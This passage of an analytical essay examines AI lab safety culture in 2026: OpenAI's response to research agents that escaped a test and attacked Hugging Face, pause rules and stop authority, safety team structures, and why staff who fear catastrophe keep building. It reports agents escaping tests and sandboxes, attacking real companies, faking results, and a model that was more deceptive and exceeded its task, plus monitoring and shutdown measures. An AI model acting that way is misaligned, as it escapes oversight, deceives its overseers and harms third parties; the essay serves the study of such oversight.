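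OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and changed its process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to block launches based on human impressions even when the measurements looked good. These changes were sensible because they gave formal standing to people who can tell that something is wrong but cannot yet measure it. However, they applied only to launches. In June 2026, the agents were taking an internal test, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so no launch review was due.

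### How far the lesson travels

Models from Meta and Anthropic got out, as OpenAI's did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the contractor Irregular mistakenly gave a Meta model internet access during a test, and the model broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictitious target. The same misconfiguration by Irregular caused three cases at Anthropic. The two competitors thus ran the same risk through a shared supplier, much as crews from two airlines misread the same approach to Washington in 1974. Irregular says it has fixed the problem and is drafting new testing standards.

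METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and examine the training data. METR had much less freedom at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company set the terms of the inquiry, though OpenAI also took the unusual step of giving outsiders about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Voluntary access matters more because European reporting duties may not cover a model that a company never puts on the market,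 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Two of the three had helped investigate the attack, and Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought. The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any trade secrets. OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information.

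Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, but whichever side is right, the dismissals may discourage reporting. The three warned that former colleagues were already becoming more hesitant. Reason's just culture depends on clear rules, and an employee who doesn't know what they can tell an authorised investigator without breaching confidentiality will probably say less to the next investigator.

### New rules for stopping a run

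OpenAI's technical report includes a plan for a new response protocol that will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. Monitors now read models' reasoning and actions during training and testing that involves tools, and they page staff at any hour about the most serious alerts.

The most important change shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that the safety, security and research teams receive the most serious alerts together and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under such a rule, the on-call staff of 27 June would have needed a reason to continue. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically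 if nobody answers the page, which would make stopping depend less on who is on duty.

Within weeks, an incident tested the new arrangements. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline during training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Detection was much faster than in July, when agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert exposed them. But if this counted as one of the most serious alerts, as an escape onto the internet presumably should, staff exceeded their own time limit for stopping the run by roughly two hours.

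The delay may have been technical. Tom's Hardware reports that David Robinson cited a recent incident, possibly the same one, in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. The authority to stop an agent is worth little if the shutdown fails, so a lab needs to rehearse its shutdowns.

### When work did stop

OpenAI stopped or withheld important work several times between August and October 2026. The table shows the main cases.

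| What stopped | Stated grounds | How long | Did a serious incident come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release (August) | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a coming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities | Two weeks, though the largest run waited until 28 August | Yes |
| Training, evaluation and tool use with OpenAI's most capable models (September) | The agent that reached a public chatbot | Until OpenAI had taken further precautions | Yes, a smaller one |
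| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | Poor results in tests of honesty and of staying within its authorised task | OpenAI dropped the planned release | None reported for this model |

The August pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its announcement it named the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for slowing down.

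The other reason was a rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which committed the company to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have done so. A written threshold like this can trigger a pause before anyone gets hurt, but it is open to interpretation. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought that, on a plain reading, the models that attacked Hugging Face had already crossed it. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions about this.

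OpenAI reported that the pause caused large costs and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This counts in the company's favour, because a durable safety culture has to hold even when it is expensive and slows research.

OpenAI's own tests then determined when the delay could end. *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra OpenAI's most aligned model so far. In a simulation based on the July attack, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026). Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, the shared code that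 other programs depend on. Both results can be true because the tests measured different things. But a lab that uses its own tests to decide when to resume can miss whatever those tests leave out, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to that model, is the most encouraging of the three. In internal tests, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its task without asking. It was also less likely to give up on difficult work, which customers would have liked. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

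OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra even though no reported incident with the model forced it to, which is the kind of decision it had promised after the GPT-4o update. But it did so eight days after the September escape, while its handling of rogue agents was under intense scrutiny, and nobody knows whether it would have done the same in a quiet year. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but argues that a private business should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

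Anthropic did not join the August pause, saying its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That was a bold claim so soon after its own models' break-ins. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not postpone a major training run until November, and it said no incident had prompted the delay.

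### Who formally holds stop authority

At OpenAI, an internal panel of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, sits above both. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, this committee can halt a release even when the Preparedness Framework would allow it. It oversaw the review of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI did not mention the committee in either announcement about the August pause.

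Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for making sure the company follows the policy. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework referred such decisions to internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, and gave no single person the final say. A named officer is easy to hold to account but works for the chief executive she may have to oppose. A council is hard to convene at short notice, though it can outlast any of its members. OpenAI's board committee is formally the most independent of the three, but it can act only on what managers tell it or what it thinks to ask about.

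All these bodies mainly deal with releases and with models that reach a defined threshold. None of them would have met about the alert of 27 June, when the decision fell to whoever was on call. For a danger that develops within days, the on-call engineer's authority matters more than the board's. She needs to be able to stop a run while still unsure, without first reaching an executive. Someone more senior can decide later whether to restart it, and that decision should not belong to the team waiting for the results.

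## Separate safety teams, merged teams and lone advocates

When an on-call engineer finds agents leaving notes for one another, she needs a colleague who can tell her what that means. Whether she has one depends partly on where the lab puts its safety staff.

Labs use four basic arrangements, often several at once. A separate research team has its own leader, projects and computing budget. A review team checks each model and has a formal say in whether the lab releases it. Embedded specialists work inside a product or training team and answer to its manager. A lab can also do without safety specialists and make safety part of every job.

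| Arrangement | What it learns | What it can block | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research team | A lot about how models misbehave, little about next week's launch | Only its own projects | Isolation: colleagues respect its papers and carry on as before |
| Review team | What the launch team submits, often late | A release, if the leaders back it | The review becomes a formality, or the danger arises when no release is due |
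| Embedded specialists | Design decisions as colleagues make them | Small things, by persuasion | Capture: they take on the priorities of the team they should be checking |
| Everyone's duty | Potentially anything an employee notices | Whatever ordinary staff have authority to stop | Nobody is responsible for the gaps between teams |

None of these arrangements would have been enough alone at OpenAI in the early summer of 2026, when nobody made sure that alignment researchers heard about the agents' message board and no release review was due. A lab can combine them, as the US Navy does in SUBSAFE.

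### OpenAI's succession of teams

OpenAI has tried most of these arrangements. In July 2023 it announced a separate research team in *Introducing Superalignment*, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability to do much of the work. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years.

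OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power covered only what it had secured by July 2023, and the company expected several teams to contribute to the work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that nobody told the Superalignment team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled the amount annually, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. A team that received 20 units every year would get about 5% of the total, and one that received 5 units every year would get about 1.3%. Even on the reading of the promise most convenient to OpenAI, calling the 1–2% that the team reportedly received a slow start would be a poor defence, because Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources agreed that the team never got close to the promised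 share. Tech Brew adds that the computing power it did get was on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. According to Kahn's sources, executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win such arguments, so the team depended on his standing with colleagues despite the public promise behind it. In November 2023 he voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he never came back to work after Altman's return. Five sources said the computing shortages then got worse, though another said they had existed from the beginning.

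Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating its members more thoroughly into its other research to achieve its safety goals, according to IBNS's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024). Leike gave a different explanation. Goldman and Kahn report that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", and he wrote that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind".

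Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Researchers have learned a great deal from the faults of real models, so there is a reasonable case for changing what the team studied in this way. But that doesn't explain why the company had promised the computing power and then refused it.

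Staff kept leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that of some 30 people who had been working on the safety of human-level AI, about 16 remained by August. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up".

Another team, AGI Readiness, advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AI as capable as people. It ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage said he wanted more freedom to publish, and that OpenAI would move his colleagues to other teams. Rosie Campbell was among the next to leave. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* says that departing staff often cited a changing culture and too little investment in safety.

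OpenAI kept a review body, the Safety Advisory Group, throughout. Its leader serves for one year, which the company said would balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives", according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The company had also divided its work on catastrophic risks among several teams after two heads of that work moved on. Rotating the post is a sensible precaution against departures, because the group doesn't come to depend on one person. But a one-year leader has little time to build the kind of influence that Sutskever lost.

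OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026. It was a small group that mainly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, though some news reports described it as the successor to Superalignment. OpenAI called its end a routine reorganisation and said the work would continue elsewhere. It made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI still had an alignment research team, and *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* quotes its aims. Counting disbanded teams therefore exaggerates how much safety research the company gave up.

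The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, and Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, left. The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) quotes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and power to delay a product. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that the company kept a separate head of preparedness, responsible for severe risks.

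The early signals of the attack on Hugging Face came in May and June, when safety still had its own head, and they did not reach the people who would have understood them. That makes it harder to blame the merger for the attack, which began the day after news of the merger broke. It also seems to strengthen Chen's argument for moving safety staff closer to model development. The merged organisation shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, so safety staff could block a launch at least once while reporting to a research executive.

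The company's reasoning is less convincing because it also gave integration as the reason for dispersing the Superalignment team in 2024, and two years later it still needed to integrate safety with research. Staff also kept leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and the former safety leader Sandhini Agarwal among those who had left by mid-August, and cites a Wired report that the alignment teams were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* likewise describes a job that people keep leaving.

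### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI, to start a company that would put safety first. Leike joined Anthropic soon after he resigned. The company has separate teams for alignment research, interpretability and protection against misuse, as well as a Responsible Scaling Officer.

In *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 forum discussion, Buck Shlegeris wrote that Anthropic had many people who would try to implement reasonable safety techniques, so one more would add relatively little. Having many such people is an advantage, but the company still repeatedly exposed its models' reasoning to scoring code.

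Google DeepMind also combines research teams with review bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council. One of its safety researchers, Rohin Shah, argued in the same discussion that information flows poorly by default in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people. He said companies have to work against this constantly, and that the result is bad even when they do. He acknowledged that he might be overgeneralising from Google, but he would bet that more employees at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree with him than disagree. If he is right, a lab cannot solve the problem by reorganising alone.

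xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went furthest towards making safety everyone's duty. In February 2026 it lost two cofounders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). One of the cofounders, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety. Norman Mu, who led a safety team that had produced xAI's first risk management framework, also left. When former employees said that the safety organisation was effectively dead, Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety". He dismissed the alternative as a "fake department with no power" that exists to reassure outsiders, and said that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either.

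Musk is partly right, because a department without power can make a company look more careful than it is. But INSAG also wanted to involve everyone in safety, and it did not think this made independent units unnecessary. For years, SpaceX itself has had a vice-president responsible for the reliability of its rockets, whatever the company calls that person's staff. Regulators can also ground a rocket or force a carmaker to fix its cars, so outsiders check the work of engineers at both SpaceX and Tesla.

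A shared duty for safety also requires staff to believe their boss wants them to carry it out. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports a former employee's claim that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Former employees may have grievances, and Musk said some had left in a restructuring to improve "speed of execution".

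Safety work did not stop altogether. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that SpaceX, which xAI is now part of, included safety upgrades in its Grok 4.7 model. But Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who says the company fired him for raising safety concerns, which everyone is supposed to do under Musk's principle. The lawsuit gives only one side's account, but if the accusation is true, colleagues who saw the firing would have learned that raising a safety concern is a personal risk.

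### Advocates who carry the risk themselves

Researchers have studied that risk among staff who promote responsible AI, a field that covers fairness, privacy and accountability more than the control of powerful models. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or privacy worries, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded.

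Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics workers, but this did not oblige anyone to act on their recommendations. Product managers controlled the time and money, and executives set launch dates, so a recommendation that threatened to delay a launch could fail even if nobody opposed it. One former engineer said that no vice-president was willing to defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

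Targets made this worse because companies rewarded staff for growth in revenue or users, while the benefits of an ethical change were hard to measure. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by ignoring a problem than by slowing its platform down, and he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers also asked ethics workers what fairness score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer.

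Frequent reorganisations then undid whatever progress the advocates had made. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Because the ethics workers had little authority, they relied on personal relationships, and each reorganisation broke some of those. OpenAI's safety staff have presumably had similar experiences.

Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because each had to win support for the work, as a founder wins over investors. Some became good at it. A doctoral student who had worked at several companies avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams build a better product. Others found the strain too great. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left when he realised he would probably be the one to discover a problem just before a launch, and that nobody would protect him if he spoke up. Ali and colleagues found that people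 from marginalised backgrounds faced this pressure more often.

In an interview, a director outside the ethics field said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because his company was well managed and such issues "rarely surface". But academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

An earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), found much the same isolation. It drew on interviews, mostly 60 to 90 minutes long, with 26 people from 19 organisations on four continents. All of them did practical work in the field, and the study excluded people who only did research. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did so as volunteers outside their official jobs. Some companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model that was about to go into use.

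Most of these organisations acted under pressure from the press or the law. One way to get attention in a meeting was to ask what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop where 13 small groups discussed how such companies could improve. One of the main recommendations was to let people at several levels veto a project. Nobody tested whether this works, but it addresses the problem in both studies, because an employee with a veto doesn't need to find a sympathetic vice-president.

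Neither study measured how common these experiences are. The researchers found many interviewees through personal referrals, and people with a complaint may have been more eager or more afraid to talk.

Findings about ethics staff also apply imperfectly to alignment staff. Alignment researchers at frontier labs often build the models themselves, and some of their methods, such as training on human feedback, have greatly improved the product. Rival labs compete to hire them. The chief executives of these labs say publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic, whereas several of the ethics workers struggled to convince anyone that ethics was their employer's concern. The interviews also took place in 2019 and around 2022, before the current AI race had really begun.

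These advantages should make alignment staff harder to ignore. The Superalignment team had nearly all of them, including a cofounder, yet its requests for computing power still conflicted with an older priority. Ethics staff have a different advantage, because they can often show who a biased model harms today, while an alignment researcher may be warning of a harm that has never happened.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

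A lab could try to take this burden off individuals by appointing someone to object. If criticism is her job, nobody can accuse her of disloyalty, but she may also have less effect.

In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups that discussed a problem with a sincere dissenter to groups that had a devil's advocate, whom the experimenters had openly asked to disagree. Groups with the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more original ones, even when the other groups knew that their devil's advocate really believed the position she had been told to argue.

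Nemeth's explanation is that people respond to the dissenter's conviction as well as her arguments. Someone who disagrees sincerely takes a social risk, so her colleagues wonder what she has noticed that they haven't. Someone who is only playing the dissenter risks nothing and can't be argued out of the position, so her colleagues have little reason to engage. They may even feel they have considered the other side just because they heard somebody recite it.

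The experiment measured how well people thought after hearing dissent, and did not show that a sincere dissenter wins more votes. Its participants were also strangers, with no launch date to meet and no shares in a company. Still, it suggests that a lab filling such a post should look for people who are already worried and give them formal standing, access to information and protection from dismissal, rather than assign scepticism to whoever is free. Some decisions should not depend on persuasion, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts applies regardless of how sincere the engineer on duty sounds.

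### What ten people can do

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) makes the best case for individuals. It describes a hypothetical lab that is in a hurry and occasionally mentions AI risk, but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own models might work against it. Ten employees do take it seriously, but they have little influence, and the company keeps them only because firing them would be more trouble than letting them work on the problem.

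Shlegeris thinks such a group could substantially reduce the danger if it chose its work carefully. It could collect evidence of misbehaviour to persuade the leaders, do alignment research, or install safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape. The safeguards would have to use few resources and barely inconvenience anyone else, because colleagues would remove anything that slowed them down. The group could use complicated methods as long as only its own members had to deal with the complexity. Sympathetic researchers outside the company, who would far outnumber those inside, could develop tools for it.

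The first few people who care about a danger plausibly make much more difference than the next few, because many precautions need only one competent person to think of them. Alex Mallen estimated that catching most of the training environments that exposed Claude's reasoning would have taken one person a couple of weeks. Anthropic's inexpensive check for misuse, in which the model judges its own conversations, is also the sort of measure that ten people could propose without meeting resistance.

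Shah's main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without making someone's work harder. Even a passive monitor needs access to other teams' systems, and someone has to explain how those systems work. He allowed one partial exception for monitoring the company's internal use of its models after the fact, which would disturb some people but probably not many.

The participants also disagreed about resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the lab's computing power, though their share by headcount would be 1% if the lab has about 1,000 researchers. A commenter who had argued for the higher figure thought some of the ten's projects would also appeal to other teams. Shah estimated 0.3%, because a careless company would value their work less than everyone else's.

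The difference affects what the ten could run. If they wanted monitoring like OpenAI's, with its 20% overhead, and the monitored models used 15% of a lab's computing power, the monitoring would take another 3%. That is the group's whole budget on Shlegeris's figure and ten times its budget on Shah's. The group would have to check only a sample or persuade the leaders to supply the computing power.

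A careless company could also obstruct the group by stopping it from publishing its evidence, keeping teams from sharing information, or deciding that people who worry about misaligned models are troublemakers and no longer hiring them. One commenter suggested that the most dangerous project might be run by a small trusted circle that excludes all ten. Shlegeris's plan relies on a company that is careless enough to need the group still being willing to tolerate it.

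Turnover may be the greater weakness. Of the 30 OpenAI staff Kokotajlo counted as working on the safety of human-level AI, 16 (about 53%) were still doing so in August 2024. If the ten left at that rate and nobody replaced them, about five would remain after one such period and three after two. If only one of them understood a safeguard, the chance that this person remained after two periods would be 28% (0.53^2). If three of them could maintain it, the chance that at least one remained would be about 63%, assuming each decided independently whether to leave. They might not, as Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other.

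So the ten should probably spend some of their limited time making themselves replaceable, by writing instructions, teaching engineers on other teams and choosing tools that outsiders can maintain. That work is less exciting than catching a deceptive model, and it would require a little cooperation from colleagues who, in Shlegeris's scenario, do not yet see a reason to help.

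## Why staff who accept the danger keep building, and what dissent changes

The ten worried employees in Shlegeris's scenario work among colleagues who see no reason to help. Plenty of AI researchers reject the arguments for taking catastrophic risks seriously, but in September 2026, senior people at frontier labs said publicly that they accepted them and kept building. Explaining the danger better may persuade sceptics, but it can't do much at a lab where the staff already believe in it.

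### How researchers respond to safety arguments

In early 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were divided on both. Sceptics often said that researchers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of development, or that testing would catch them before release.

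About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Many assumed that companies, governments or society were already handling the matter. Those who did not want to work on alignment often said it was not their problem, because they had other skills and research priorities. That answer is about professional identity, and a person can give it without disputing the danger.

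Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. Few of the people Gates invited agreed to take part, so those who did were probably friendlier and more curious than most. Even these people reported a lasting effect on their beliefs more than three times as often as they reported doing something new at work.

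Training may explain part of the scepticism. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI, two-thirds of them academics. All of them knew about machine-learning algorithms, but 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Similarly, 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

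Field found that such beliefs cluster into two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, while people who see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives of its own. Industry respondents were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, averaging 3.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Engineers usually reason from systems that exist, and a danger that depends on future systems can seem philosophical to them.

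Field suspects that sceptics are more often unfamiliar with the research than opposed to its premises. His own experiment gives some reason to doubt this. He randomly assigned each participant a short text, such as an essay on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved only slightly, and by similar amounts whichever text people had read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the survey does not establish that unfamiliarity causes scepticism either, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also small, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

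Agreeing with a survey statement doesn't commit anyone to much, either. In Field's sample, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

Both studies predate the summer of 2026, and neither concentrated on frontier labs, where staff have seen agents escape from their own companies' tests.

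### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon worked for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a series of posts on X. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of the posts. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

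Two of his former colleagues, both still at Anthropic, supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about AI improving itself.

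Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that senior employees worry more than junior ones, though he stressed that he was speaking only for himself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He said the companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

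Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can check, but it is not unusual. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI. Coxon's message was not new to his colleagues either. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to a New York Times report republished by the Irish Times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), which concludes that the two men had never disagreed about the facts.

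Coxon's contrast between the companies has some support. An engineer who left OpenAI in mid-2025 wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that many people there worked on safety, more than critics assume. But he saw them focus more on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with bioweapons, than on the possibility that AI might seek power.

A year later the contrast was less clear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days before, and had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. By then, at least some of OpenAI's leaders were in the position Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff.

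### The argument for staying at the front

People who accept the danger and keep working usually argue that some company will build extremely capable AI soon, whatever any one lab does, and that the companies at the front will have the most influence over how it happens. They think their own lab is more careful than the others, so it should stay at the front even if that adds some risk.

The best case for this view is that a leading lab can do things a bystander can't. It can study the most capable models before anyone else has them. It can warn software companies about weaknesses its models have found, as Anthropic did while withholding its Mythos models. Its rivals may also copy its practices. When Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise within hours. He probably wouldn't have responded so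 quickly to a lab with no frontier model.

The argument also has an international version. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if all companies in democratic countries stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade them to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any means of enforcement.

Every lab can use this argument. Only one lab can be the most careful, but staff at several may sincerely believe it is theirs, which gives each of them a reason to hurry. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, called the result "a really bad equilibrium" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He wrote that even if one lab wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. That same week, Altman responded to the Chinese company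 DeepSeek's release of an impressive, inexpensive model by promising to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward.

Suppose that a careful lab and a careless one are equally likely to reach superintelligence first, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful lab wins and 20% if the careless one does. The overall risk is 15%. If the careful lab drops out, the careless one is certain to win, but without a close rival it may spend longer on testing. The careful lab should drop out if that extra testing would cut the careless lab's risk below 15%, and stay if the risk would remain above that.

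These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate what the dispute is about. Supporters of staying need to believe that their lab is substantially safer than its rivals and that its presence does not speed those rivals up very much. The lab's employees are badly placed to judge either point impartially. Supporters would also need to say in advance what evidence would persuade them to stop, because otherwise their argument justifies continuing at any level of danger as long as another lab is worse.

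### What the job rewards

Money makes the argument easier to accept. Employees at frontier labs often hold shares, which were becoming extremely valuable in 2026. Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering in June, and Nolan reported in September that the offering could value the company at nearly $2 trillion.

A researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a three-month delay reduced their value by 4%, while everyone on Earth would benefit from the reduced risk. Her shares would also lose value if a model caused a disaster, but this gives her a financial reason to be careful only to the extent that the company would have to pay for the damage. Even if she isn't greedy, her shares can influence her by making her examine arguments for stopping more critically than arguments for carrying on.

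Safety can also help to sell shares. An analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* said that investors in Anthropic were paying for its credibility on safety. Altman, by contrast, postponed OpenAI's own offering, saying that with everything happening in safety it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI's timetable had already been slipping, so the decision may have been a smaller sacrifice than it appeared.

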